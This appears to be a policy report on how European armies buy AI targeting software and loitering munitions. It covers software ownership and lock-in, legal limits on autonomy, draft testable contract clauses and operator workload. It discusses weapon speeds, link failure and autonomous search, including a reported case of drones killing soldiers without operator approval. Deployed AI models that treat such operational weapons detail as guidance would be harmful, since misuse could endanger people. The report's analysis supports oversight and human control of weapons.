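The Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus (CFSN) is meant to let crewed jets, drones and sensors share what they detect and act together. It grew out of the abandoned joint fighter project, the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which was to include a "combat cloud", a network joining aircraft, sensors and weapons. In August 2023 BAAINBw ordered an AI development platform for FCAS from three companies: Helsing, a Rohde & Schwarz company and IBM's German subsidiary, according to Rohde & Schwarz's *BAAINBw commissions AI backbone for FCAS* (2023).

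The fighter failed partly over control of its technology. Aeronautics Magazine's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Take Center Stage as Europe Rearms Wingman Drone Fleets* attributes the failure to disputes between Dassault and Airbus over intellectual property and each company's share of the work. Defense Archives' *Germany moves to reframe FCAS with National Plans* reported that officials in Berlin were already describing CFSN as the structural successor to FCAS while the partners were still arguing.

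The Next Web's *Germany wants Helsing to build the brain of its next air war* (2026) summarises documents that Politico obtained in June 2026 on a planned €580 million contract with Helsing. The company would write the operating system and autonomy software and deliver two experimental uncrewed combat aircraft, two ground control stations and a reference architecture, which is the plan that other suppliers follow so that their products fit. The German state would own the reference architecture. MBDA Germany, Hensoldt, Rohde & Schwarz and Helsing's own aircraft maker, Grob, would be subcontractors.

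The ministry chose Helsing without open competition to write software meant to free it from depending on one company, a contradiction its own officials noticed. It considered four possible main contractors, including Airbus, MBDA Germany and Diehl, and concluded that only Helsing had supplied all the required evidence. It then invoked a national-security exemption to avoid an EU tender. The contract would pay Helsing's costs for experimental work, up to a ceiling, because nobody can set a fixed price for a product that does not exist yet. A second stage in 2027 would apparently go ahead without another vote in parliament.

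The budget committee approved the next stage of development on 8 July, including the experimental aircraft, ground stations and test facilities, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Haushaltsausschuss billigt Rüstungsprojekte für 9,5 Milliarden*. BAAINBw puts the project at more than €220 million in a statement reprinted in CPM Defence Network's *Softwarekern* (2026). The most likely explanation for the gap between that and €580 million is that the smaller sum covers only the first stage and the larger sum covers both, but the public figures do not confirm this. Both sums also pay for aircraft and ground stations, so neither is the price of the software alone.

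On 4 November 2026 BAAINBw announced that it had received the source code of the operating system, MissionOSBw. Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026) specifies that this was the first release. It came less than four months after the committee's vote, so a large part of the code probably predates the funding.

BAAINBw calls the arrangement "Government Open Source Software". The state holds the code, and the agency and the Bundeswehr may use it, adapt it and develop it further for future weapons. Unlike ordinary open-source software, the code is not public. Radar processing, sensor processing and autonomy functions are separate modules that plug into the operating system. A company can develop and test one module without touching the others, and the Bundeswehr can replace it without rebuilding the whole system.

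The hand-over therefore gives Germany the part that everything else connects to, but not necessarily control over the module that recognises targets. A company could sell the Bundeswehr a sealed module that fits the state's interface but that nobody outside the company can inspect. Germany could then remove the module but not correct it.

Access to source code is a less complete safeguard for AI than for conventional software. An engineer who has a conventional program's code can read what it does and change it, but a classifier's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training it on examples. To retrain the classifier, an army needs the weights, the training program and preferably the labelled images. BAAINBw's statement covers source code but does not mention weights or training data. That matters little for an operating system, which may need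 neither, but it would be a serious gap in a contract for target recognition.

### Ownership and subscription compared

Five contract terms largely determine how much a buyer depends on a supplier: who holds the source code, who may use the data, who may modify the product, where it runs, and what happens when the supplier leaves. The table compares MissionOSBw with targeting software sold by subscription. NATO has not published its contract for Maven, so the last column describes the usual subscription terms. A customer as large as NATO may have negotiated better ones.

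| Term | MissionOSBw | Targeting software on subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The state has a copy | The supplier keeps it |
| Right to modify | The state may adapt and develop it | The customer changes settings, the supplier changes the program |
| Data | Public statement covers the code only | The customer normally owns what it puts in; the contract decides whether the supplier may train on it |
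| Hosting | The state can choose | The customer's servers or a cloud, depending on the contract |
| If the supplier leaves | The program keeps running and another company can maintain it | Updates stop, and access may end with the licence |
| Main cost | Development, then the state's own engineers | A recurring fee |

Every sortie produces images that can be labelled and used to train targeting software. If the supplier has the right to use them, it can improve its product and sell the improved version to other customers. That can be a fair exchange for a lower price. But an army that keeps no labelled copy lacks the images it would need to train a competitor's model, so it loses its best means of switching suppliers.

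Where the software is hosted determines how quickly an army would be affected if the supplier withdrew. Software in the supplier's cloud can stop the same day. Software on the army's own servers normally keeps working, but it becomes less useful as the enemy adapts because the supplier no longer retrains it. Hensoldt says its architecture is spread over several levels, from computers at the front to the cloud, and still functions under jamming or cyberattack. This protects an army if it loses its connection, but not if the company stops sending updates.

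Governments sometimes cut off access. In March 2025, during a dispute about peace talks, the United States suspended Ukraine's use of a government portal for commercial satellite images for several days. Ukraine had other sources of images and regained access, but its military could not have prevented the suspension.

### What lock-in costs

Lock-in also costs armies money in peacetime, when nobody is threatening to withdraw the software. Suppose an army pays €20 million a year for targeting software and expects to use such software for another ten years. Suppose also that moving to an equally good competitor would cost €60 million in new interfaces, data conversion and training. The supplier can then raise its fee by up to €6 million a year, or 30%, before moving would save the army money. If open interfaces cut the cost of moving to €10 million, that limit falls to €1 million a year.

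The saving in this example is at most €5 million a year, which doesn't justify spending hundreds of millions on interfaces for this one program. The spending makes more sense if the same interfaces serve many weapons. According to hartpunkt's *MOSA* (2026), Germany has been trying this for some months by introducing a modular, open architecture in the Bundeswehr's procurement projects. Success will depend on whether suppliers keep to the common interfaces once they are under contract, since each has a reason to add features that work only with its own products. Helsing has an advantage even if it follows the rules, because its engineers know MissionOSBw better than anyone else.

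### The case for American software

American software is already available. NATO had Maven six months after it set out its requirements. The first release of MissionOSBw came 39 months after Germany ordered the AI platform for FCAS, and engineers still have to test it on experimental aircraft. The two products do different jobs, so the comparison is rough, but a European replacement for Maven would also take years.

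Maven has also been used in war on a scale that few European products have matched. US forces used it to help find targets for air strikes in the Middle East in 2024. Suppliers' claims are a bad basis for buying military AI, and Goussac and Boulanin list hype that hides a product's real abilities as one of the obstacles buyers face. Use in war is better evidence, but it shows only that staff found the software useful, not how often it was wrong.

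The third advantage is that allies share it. If 32 countries each bought their own targeting software, somebody would have to connect the systems, and a track can get lost or arrive twice at every connection.

Loss, Prochwicz Jazowska and Puglierin (2026) want Europe to be able to fight without the United States, but they accept this argument for now. In *Making Defence European Again*, a paper for the European Council on Foreign Relations, they write that the risk of Russian aggression is greatest in the next five to seven years and that Europe cannot yet be a purist about its supply chains. They consider a weapon that depends on American software better than no weapon. If a European alternative took three years, Europe would have no such weapon for about half of the dangerous period unless it used American software in the meantime.

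### The case for European control

Loss and colleagues also want to base defence on European technology wherever possible, to reduce dependence before another government can use it as leverage. They think a future US administration might actively work against European defence efforts, but they would not make that the basis for planning.

In February 2026 the allies agreed that European officers would take command of all three of NATO's joint force commands, the headquarters that would direct a war in the north, centre and south of Europe. Loss and colleagues want these commands to lead regional coalitions that can fight even if NATO as a whole does not act. If NATO holds the licence for the targeting software, such a coalition may have no right to use it. If the United States stayed out, the coalition would also need an American company to keep supporting a war that the American government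 had declined to join. Both issues should be raised with Palantir when the contract comes up for renewal.

Control takes money and time, and the label "European" can be misleading. Software whose source code is held by a German agency in Koblenz is still foreign to an Estonian officer. FCAS collapsed among three EU members that all wanted European control but disagreed about which of them should have it. BAAINBw says it wants MissionOSBw to be a common base for the Bundeswehr's own future air-combat systems. Germany could make it more useful by giving allies the code on the same terms. This would cost little, but Germany would have to share decisions about the interfaces.

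The EU's SAFE loans push buyers toward European software, because SAFE's rule on design control makes it hard to use the loans for American targeting software. Governments that pay from their own budgets, as Germany does, can still choose either.

### What to insist on

Loss and colleagues are right about the next few years. Removing Maven from NATO now would leave its headquarters worse off for the sake of a European product that does not exist yet. But this is a reason to use American software, and a weak one for accepting whatever terms come with it. A buyer can ask for several protections without owning the program:

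- a copy of the source code and model weights with a neutral third party, which releases them if the supplier stops its service
- hosting on servers that the buyer controls
- all data, including the labels, in a format that a competitor can read
- the power to set thresholds, ranking rules and target libraries without asking the supplier
- a notice period long enough to install a replacement

A supplier will charge for these, and may refuse the first. The fourth is the most important to insist on, because it affects every strike, not only what happens if the relationship breaks down. A headquarters could easily test the others in peacetime by running a yearly exercise with the supplier's connection off and the supplier's staff at home, to see which steps of the chain still work.

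Owning the code doesn't make Germany independent if only the supplier can work with it. BAAINBw needs engineers who can build MissionOSBw from the source code and find and repair faults without Helsing's help, and such engineers are scarce. The first flight of a module from one of Helsing's competitors on the experimental aircraft will be a fair test of Germany's independence.

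## What human control do law and policy require?

An army that sets its own targeting thresholds still has to know the legal limits on them. The rules vary widely in how binding they are, and the most explicit wording on human control applies to some of the smallest sums of money.

| Rule | Force | What it requires of humans | Purchases it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | Binding | Verify targets, limit civilian harm, call off unlawful attacks | All |
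| Article 36 review | Binding on parties to the 1977 protocol | A legal check before use | New weapons |
| European Defence Fund (EDF) Regulation | Condition for EU grants | Meaningful human control over strikes on people | Development with EDF money |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Human oversight of high-risk systems | None that are exclusively military |
| NATO principles, summit declarations | Political promise | Control, judgement or responsibility, in varying words | None directly |
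| UN text of September 2026 | Consensus among experts, not law | Control and human judgement | None yet |

### The laws of war leave room for automation

Additional Protocol I, which binds Britain and every EU member state, puts duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. The protocol doesn't require a human to approve each strike, but a machine can't hold a legal duty, so people must still be able to carry out these duties whatever weapon they use.

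How much human control the law requires depends on how long before impact a strike is approved and where it takes place. At the HX-2 drone's top speed of 220 km/h, an operator who approves a strike three seconds before impact leaves almost no time for the scene to change. If the operator approves it a minute before impact, the drone is 3.7 km away, and a bus could reach the target before the drone does. A drone that hunts tanks by itself might therefore be lawful in an empty area but unlawful beside a busy road.

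In an Article 36 review, a state's reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects. The question about aiming is the hardest for a loitering munition with target recognition, and the answer depends on error rates that only tests can measure. Reviewers can approve a weapon only for some circumstances, for example by allowing autonomous search in open country but not near towns. The army then has to put that limit into its instructions or the software.

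The review has weaknesses as a safeguard. The requirement binds only the parties to the protocol, which do not include the United States, and no international body can demand to see the results. Goussac and Boulanin point out that the protocol also does not define "weapon, means or method of warfare". Software that ranks targets does not fire anything, so a ministry could decide that it is not a weapon and skip the review, even though the software determines which targets an officer looks at first.

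### When is an update a new weapon?

A ministry can review a rifle once and rely on the result for decades. A loitering munition may get new software every few months, and because the protocol leaves "new" undefined, it is unclear which versions need another review. Three imaginary updates to the same drone show the difficulty:

- A patch that steadies the drone in strong wind leaves the legal questions as they were.
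- A classifier retrained on winter images still looks for tanks, but it may make different mistakes, so the reviewers' old evidence may no longer hold.
- An update that removes the operator's approval turns the drone into an autonomous weapon system, although the airframe and warhead are the same.

In *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026), the law firm CMS recommends a legal review before deployment and another whenever a system's functions change materially. That rule would require a review of the third update but might not require one of the second, because a retrained classifier performs the same function. It would be better to require a new review after any change that undermines the evidence the reviewers relied on.

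This would create a lot of work. If Germany's three suppliers of loitering munitions each issued an update every two months, the reviewers would face 18 versions a year. Most would need only a short check if the test centre shares its comparison of the old and new versions. Goussac and Boulanin suggest that the contract require repeated assessment as the system changes and oblige the supplier to hand over the documents reviewers need.

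### Conditions on EU money

The EDF has the EU's clearest rule on human control. Its 2021 regulation bars grants for lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over decisions to select and engage targets in strikes against people. It exempts early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

The EU's funding rule is worded more narrowly than CMS's conclusion that the EU will not fund fully autonomous weapons that take humans out of life-and-death decisions. The rule clearly excludes a drone that hunts individual soldiers by itself. Lawyers could argue either way about a drone that picks out a tank by itself, since the software is looking for a vehicle but the tank has people inside. No binding EU law defines "meaningful" human control, so a supplier could also claim that an operator with one second to press a button has it.

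The rule may soon matter in practice. Small UAS, a project from the 2024 funding round, is developing a swarm of ten AI-coordinated drones. A person can hardly follow ten video feeds at once, so if the swarm were armed, its developers would have to show how the operator controls each strike.

The condition applies only to the grant, so when a project ends and a ministry buys the finished weapon with its own money, the fund has no control over how the next software version works. The fund is also tiny compared with what ministries spend on equipment.

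SAFE, EDIP and the Ukraine Support Loan are separate laws with their own rules on what the money may buy, so the EDF's bar does not automatically apply to them. A ministry has to look for an equivalent clause in each scheme. This matters most for SAFE, because its loans can pay for thousands of weapons, while a grant helps to develop a prototype. The SAFE conditions that get the most attention concern the origin of parts, joint buying and control over design. A state can meet all of these and still buy a weapon that chooses its own targets, so they are not a substitute for a rule on human control. None of the four schemes pays for Germany's loitering munitions.

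### How narrow is the AI Act's military exclusion?

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk civilian systems, but it exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments often treat this as a blanket exemption for defence, though there are two arguments that it is narrower.

The EU AI Act's military exclusion covers an AI system only while it is used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A surveillance drone is therefore outside the Act while it watches enemy artillery, but may come under it when the army lends it to border guards or the police. CMS stresses this because many AI systems have both military and civilian uses.

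The second comes from the EU's Court of Justice, which interprets national security exceptions narrowly. In 2021, in a case brought by a Slovenian soldier, it held that the EU's working-time rules can cover soldiers on some peacetime duties, such as guarding a barracks. By the same reasoning, a state might have to show that a use of AI is military rather than just declare it.

This second argument is weaker for weapons. In the Slovenian case the Court was interpreting a law that did not clearly exclude soldiers, whereas the AI Act contains an explicit military exclusion, and its preamble calls international law the more appropriate framework for military AI. A loitering munition is clearly outside the Act. The narrow reading matters much more for cameras, small drones and data-fusion software that companies sell to both armies and police forces. Even for these products, the Act could be enforced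 only after someone noticed that a military system was being used for civilian work.

### What governments promise

National policies use different words for human control, and the differences affect what each ministry could buy. Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement", though some officials want to loosen this. Austria told a UN meeting in September 2026 that "humans must always remain in control over autonomous weapons systems". The previous German government's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are completely beyond human control. The French defence ministry's ethics committee took a similar position the same year.

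In 2022 France, Germany, the Netherlands and four other European states proposed a "two-tier" approach at the UN. States would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and would regulate the rest, including by ensuring appropriate human control. The ban would cover almost nothing that a European army wants to buy, because a weapon that a commander launches into a chosen area for a set time is never completely outside human control. The rules for other weapons therefore matter more, but the word "appropriate" leaves their requirements almost entirely open.

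Summit declarations carry political weight but create no legal obligations. The Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Weapon Systems came out of the AI Action Summit in February 2025. A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands began in 2023, produced a Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024. At the next REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, fewer than half of the countries present endorsed the closing document, and the United States and China did not endorse it.

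Goussac and Boulanin compared nine such documents, from governments, the European Parliament, NATO and the summits, and sorted their contents into seven principles. Reliability, safety and security appear most often, and a separate principle on the human role appears least often. This ranking somewhat understates the agreement on human control, because the documents also cover it under responsibility. Still, governments find it easier to promise reliable weapons than to specify what a person must do before a weapon fires.

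### What the UN talks produced

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts met under a Dutch chair for 30 days over three years and adopted a text on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called it "an important step in the regulation of lethal autonomous weapon systems", according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

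The chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the text at a meeting a few days later, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text describes the weapons it covers, affirms that the laws of war apply to them, and requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance. It also lists measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life and to keep people accountable. Under an earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), states were to refrain from acquiring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully, apart from the minimum needed for training and developing countermeasures.

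States interpret the consensus text quite differently. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia sees no need for new restrictions and wants each state to choose its own form of human control. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye, a NATO member, said the references to control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Under Türkiye's reading, a government could accept the whole text and still buy a drone that strikes without the operator's approval.

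The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) went further in its working paper for the final session (2026), which proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting others to objects that are military "by nature". A tank is military by nature, whereas a civilian lorry carrying shells becomes a lawful target only through its use. A classifier can learn to recognise a tank, but it can't easily identify a lorry's cargo from the air. The ICRC's limit therefore suits the software's abilities better than any general phrase about control does, and a ministry could adopt it without waiting for a treaty.

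Support for negotiations was broad. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) counted 76 states that were ready to negotiate on the experts' text. Seventy of them are parties to the convention, a majority of its members. The organisation belongs to the campaign against autonomous weapons, but it bases the count on public statements. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a resolution on these weapons in a UN General Assembly committee in October. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the convention's Review Conference, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end.

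The Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts have two years to develop an instrument, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called the result watered down. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made a treaty mandate impossible.

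Both descriptions are fair, but the timetable matters more to procurement agencies. Even if the experts finish a binding protocol in 2028, it will take effect only six months after 20 states accept it, and it will bind only the states that have accepted it. Germany's last planned drone unit is due to be operational in 2029. Europe will therefore buy its first generation of AI-equipped attack drones under the current rules.

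### Three demands on a buyer

Until then, any requirement stricter than the laws of war has to come from the buyers themselves. Goussac and Boulanin conclude from existing laws and promises that buyers must question the need for a system, test the supplier's claims independently, and establish who is responsible. The Canadian and Dutch defence ministries helped to pay for the study, and SIPRI and the Canadian ministry presented it alongside the UN talks in March 2026. This shows that the ministries are interested in the subject, but not that they have adopted the recommendations.

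Questioning the need means asking whether a weapon without AI could do the same job, and whether the army could realistically use the AI lawfully. These questions are more useful when asked about each function than about the whole weapon. An HX-2 needs to navigate when jammers block GPS, and AI is a good way to do that. It is less clear that the HX-2 also needs to search for targets, since Helsing's own sales chief said Ukraine would leave that function off. A ministry that buys the function should be able to say which missions require it. Goussac and Boulanin warn that close cooperation with suppliers can otherwise let industry shape the army's requirements.

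Independent testing is the most expensive of the three demands. Goussac and Boulanin distinguish asking for assurances from checking them. A contract that requires a company to certify its own error rate lets the state blame the company for failures but does little to protect civilians near the front.

Responsibility is harder to assign for a stream of updates than for a single delivery. Suppose a retrained classifier labels an ambulance as a military lorry. The supplier trained it, the test centre passed the previous version, a reviewer approved the weapon two years ago, and an officer installed the update. Each could blame someone else. Spiral development makes this problem worse unless one named person decides on each release. Britain's JSP 936 helps by making senior officers answerable, but a commander with hundreds of systems can't judge every update.

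### What public contracts reveal

Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to establish how states build their promises about responsible AI into faster procurement. Britain's Integrated Procurement Model, for example, introduces expert checks at the start of a programme but does not explain how the ministry's AI principles should shape a purchase. The closest thing to a template comes from a 2022 US defence department plan, which called for standard AI contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring, and what happens when a system can't meet the department's ethical principles.

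Germany's public record is also thin. The Bundestag's agenda contains almost nothing about the terms for the loitering munitions, and the best-known conditions concern money and testing. The public knows from companies and journalists that a soldier must approve each strike, but nobody outside the ministry can check whether the contract requires this or the supplier merely offers it as a setting.

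The clause requiring approval doesn't need to be secret, though a classifier's thresholds may have to be. Helsing has already described the approval step in detail to trade journalists, so Russia would learn little if the clause were published.

### What a testable clause looks like

"Meaningful human control" is too vague for a test centre to use as a pass-or-fail requirement. The three clauses below are examples for a drone like the HX-2, and the numbers would need adjusting for the weapon and the mission.

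> The drone shall begin its final dive only after an operator has approved the target on screen. If the operator refuses, does not respond within 20 seconds or loses the link before approving, the drone shall break off. The army will test this in 300 approaches, and the version fails if the drone dives even once without approval.

If the drone passes all 300 approaches, the army can be 95% confident that it would dive without approval in fewer than 1% of cases. Testers can do most of this on the ground by feeding recorded video to the drone's real computer, so the test need not use up 300 drones. A government that wants to allow strikes without approval could add an exception to the clause, specifying the area and the type of target, which would at least force it to decide openly. The clause does not ensure that the operator looks carefully before pressing the button.

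> The software shall propose as targets no more than four of the 10,000 different civilian objects in a set of recordings that the supplier has never seen. At the same settings, it shall find at least 80% of the military vehicles in a second set of recordings.

Four errors in 10,000 recordings are few enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below 1 in 1,000. An army could show the same with 3,000 recordings and no errors, but that test is unfair to good suppliers. Software with a true error rate of 1 in 5,000 would fail it about 45% of the time but pass the larger test about 95% of the time. The second sentence of the clause is necessary because software that never proposes anything would make no errors. The result holds only for the landscapes and seasons in the recordings, so the test for a drone to be used in Lithuania needs recordings of Lithuanian farms in the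 snow.

> The supplier shall give at least 30 days' notice of any release that changes what the software recognises, where it aims or what the operator sees. The notice shall include a description of the change, the sources of the new training data and the test results. A named officer shall take advice from a legal reviewer before deciding whether to install the release, and may shorten the notice period to 48 hours in writing. The supplier shall support the previous version for six months.

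This clause lists the changes that send a version back to the lawyers, which avoids the argument about what counts as "new". Thirty days is too long in a war where a countermeasure can spread within weeks, so the officer needs the shorter option, and the signature records who took the risk. Suppliers will want to be paid for maintaining two versions at once. The army should pay, because without the old version an officer who distrusts an update can only install it anyway or ground the drones.

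## How much control does the operator keep in combat?

A contract can require a drone to wait for an operator's approval, but giving that approval takes seconds in a flight that can last more than an hour. The table shows what the operator of an HX-2 or a similar loitering munition can do at each point in the flight.

| Moment | What the operator can see | What they can change | What they can stop |
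|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | A report with coordinates and a description | Target, search area, timing | Everything, by not launching |
| Target proposal | Live video and the object the software has marked | Accept, reject, or send the drone elsewhere | The strike |
| After lock-on, link working | The same video, closing in fast | Almost nothing | The dive, if there is an abort command and enough time |
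| After the link fails | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

### From launch to impact

The operator has the most control before launch, but also the least information. The HX-2 drone cruises at 80–90 km/h and reaches its top speed only in the final dive, according to The Odessa Journal's *Helsing boosts Ukraine’s defense with delivery of 1,950 AI loitering munitions*. It therefore takes about 35 minutes to reach a target 50 km away, and the report of the target's position is at least that old when the drone arrives. By then the target may have left and civilians may have come, so approving a launch is closer to approving a search for the target than a strike on it.

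The operator's approval means most when the system proposes a target, because the operator sees the place as it is now. In the Bundeswehr's trials at Ohrdruf, munitions circled until they received a target over the data link, and the operator could then send them in, Spartanat reported. But the operator's view is narrow, and people sheltering behind a lorry may be outside it.

The operator's role at this point can also shrink. In mid-2025 Helsing said Ukraine would not use the HX-2's automatic target recognition. In 2026 a crew near Pokrovsk told DW the drone could identify targets independently and that the pilot confirmed its selection. Either the setting changed within a year or the two descriptions refer to different functions. If the setting changed, pilots of the same drone went from choosing targets to confirming them.

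After lock-on, the drone steers itself. According to Rheinmetall's *Loitering Munition System FV-014*, the operator can still abort the mission if conditions change, but only if there is enough time. STARK's *VIRTUS* gives a dive speed of 250 km/h, or about 70 metres a second, for the company's own drone. At that speed, if an operator needs two seconds to notice someone walking up to the target and press a button, the drone flies another 140 metres, and it still needs room to pull out of the dive.

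### When the radio link fails

Armies tend to place jammers near valuable targets, so a drone is most likely to lose its link when the operator has to approve the strike. If drones abandon their attack whenever they lose contact, the enemy can protect a headquarters with a jammer alone. Engineers respond by having the drone handle navigation, search, recognition and the final dive itself. The operator's approval is then the only step that still needs the link, which creates military pressure to remove it too.

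A buyer can have the drone abort, continue to a target that the operator has already approved, or search again and strike by itself.

If Helsing's HX-2 loses contact before it has an approved target, it aborts and flies back to where it last had contact, so that the operator can reassess the situation and give it another task. The return uses battery time, and some drones will never get another chance to strike. Suppose jamming cuts the link before approval on half of all flights, and half of those drones achieve nothing. The army then needs a third more drones for the same number of strikes. If jamming does this on nine flights in ten, the army needs about 80% more. A government can calculate this cost of human approval and decide to accept it.

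Letting a drone continue on its own to an approved target is the least controversial use of autonomy, because a person has agreed to that strike. The HX-2 does this once the operator has given the strike command, and the Bundeswehr counts on the same behaviour to resist jamming. The drone must then hit the object the operator approved, and Helsing says its software finds that object again with 99.9% accuracy by comparing its appearance, position, direction and timing. The Odessa Journal mentions no test behind this figure, which would take about 3,000 error-free attempts to support.

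An operator's approval can also be out of date by the time the drone strikes. The FV-014 has a range of up to 100 km, but its data link reaches only 60 km. Unless something relays the signal, the "continuous human-in-the-loop control" that Rheinmetall advertises ends there. If the drone flies 100 km in its 70 minutes, the operator would have to approve a strike at that distance almost half an hour before impact. The company's description does not explain how control works beyond 60 km. A contract should therefore require the drone to break off its attack a set time after the link fails, for example 30 seconds.

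If a drone searches again, no human decides what it targets. Simon Brünjes of Helsing said that the company was not enabling this for Ukraine "at the moment", because the drones operate on Ukrainian territory. That reason would not apply to a strike inside Russia. Helsing also advertises that the HX-2 can search for and engage targets without a signal while a human stays "in or on the loop". Both claims can be true only if the person approves the target before the signal disappears, since nobody can supervise a drone they can't reach. Stark describes the Virtus's resilient data link but not what the drone does when that link fails. Aborting should cost Stark's customers less, because the Virtus can land.

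At least one developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, says he has already tried the last option. He says ten of the company's drones cut their own links near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, searched an area and killed Russian soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that "everything it sees will be killed" and that his company has not repeated the trial, as AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports. The operators had no video. Small Wars Journal notes that such attacks may leave no logs or recordings, so an army that lets its drones search again may also be unable to find out whom they hit.

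### One operator, many drones

Helsing says its Altra software lets one operator direct dozens of drones. EDR Magazine's *Rheinmetall successfully demonstrates launch of the FV-014 loitering munition system* reports that Rheinmetall designed the FV-014 so that one operator can control several, and that a single launcher can hold up to 18. It also says a flight of up to 70 minutes gives the operator enough time to choose a target and decide. That is plausible when the operator controls one drone, but less certain when they control several.

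Researchers estimate how many robots one person can handle with a formula called fan-out. It divides the average time a robot can go without attention by the time each interruption takes. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of civilian inspection drones, estimated that each drone needed its pilot about once every 263 seconds, which led to a fleet of about ten. The same method gives a rough time budget for strikes, under these assumptions:

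- The target area is 50 km away, so each drone can spend about 35 minutes there.
- Each drone proposes one object every five minutes, whether it is a real target or a false one.
- The operator needs ten seconds to switch to a drone's video and understand what it shows.
- The operator does nothing else.

With *n* drones, the operator has 300/*n* − 10 seconds to judge each proposal. The last column shows a harder case, in which a convoy appears, every drone proposes a vehicle at once, and the vehicles are out of sight after a minute. The operator then has 60/*n* − 10 seconds for each.

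| Drones | Seconds to judge each target, proposals evenly spaced | Seconds to judge each target, all in one minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 50 |
| 2 | 140 | 20 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | none |
| 18 | 7 | none |
| 24 | 2–3 | none |

An operator with a full launcher of 18 would see 126 proposals in 35 minutes and have about seven seconds for each. If the operator spends a third of the time on the radio and the map, that falls to one second. The convoy case is worse, because even five drones leave the operator too little time to look.

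When proposals arrive evenly, the time the operator has for each depends heavily on how often the software makes them. If each drone made a proposal only every 15 minutes, an operator with 18 drones would have 50 seconds for each. Better software that made fewer false proposals would therefore also give the operator more time. It would help much less with the convoy, where all the proposals may be correct. A buyer could limit each operator to two or three waiting proposals and keep the other drones circling, though some targets would get away. This seems better than limiting the number of drones in the air, since a drone on its way to the area needs little attention.

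### Do people check what the software proposes?

Automation bias is the habit of following a machine's advice without checking it enough. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested it with simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

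When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58% of cases in the first experiment, with 135 people, and in 67% in the second, with 423. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. The robot had told them it could make mistakes. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their participants were not soldiers and that the task does not resemble real targeting.

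West Point cadets were much less likely than members of the public to follow wrong advice from an AI, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compares an experiment on 236 cadets with an earlier survey of 702 university-educated young people from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by its wings and tail, then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst. When the AI was wrong and the picture was clear enough to check, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task.

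Training may explain part of the gap between the two experiments, but not all of it, since even the public in the aircraft test followed bad advice much less often than the participants in the drone simulation. The more likely reason is that people could compare the aircraft with a guide, while the simulated drone operators had to rely on memory. This is a reason to give operators a clear live picture rather than a label and a confidence score. The cadets also switched almost twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. That is sensible if the claim is true, but a supplier's exaggerated accuracy figure could make crews less careful.

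Experience doesn't fully protect people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. A drone crew whose software has been right all week faces a similar risk.

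Warnings about AI errors seem to do little while people are using the AI. In an experiment on sorting coloured patterns, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that people who received wrong advice made errors in 32% of those cases if they had been warned and 35% if they had not, against 4% for people without AI. The warning helped more after the AI was gone, when the error rates were 15% for people who had been warned and 24% for those who had not.

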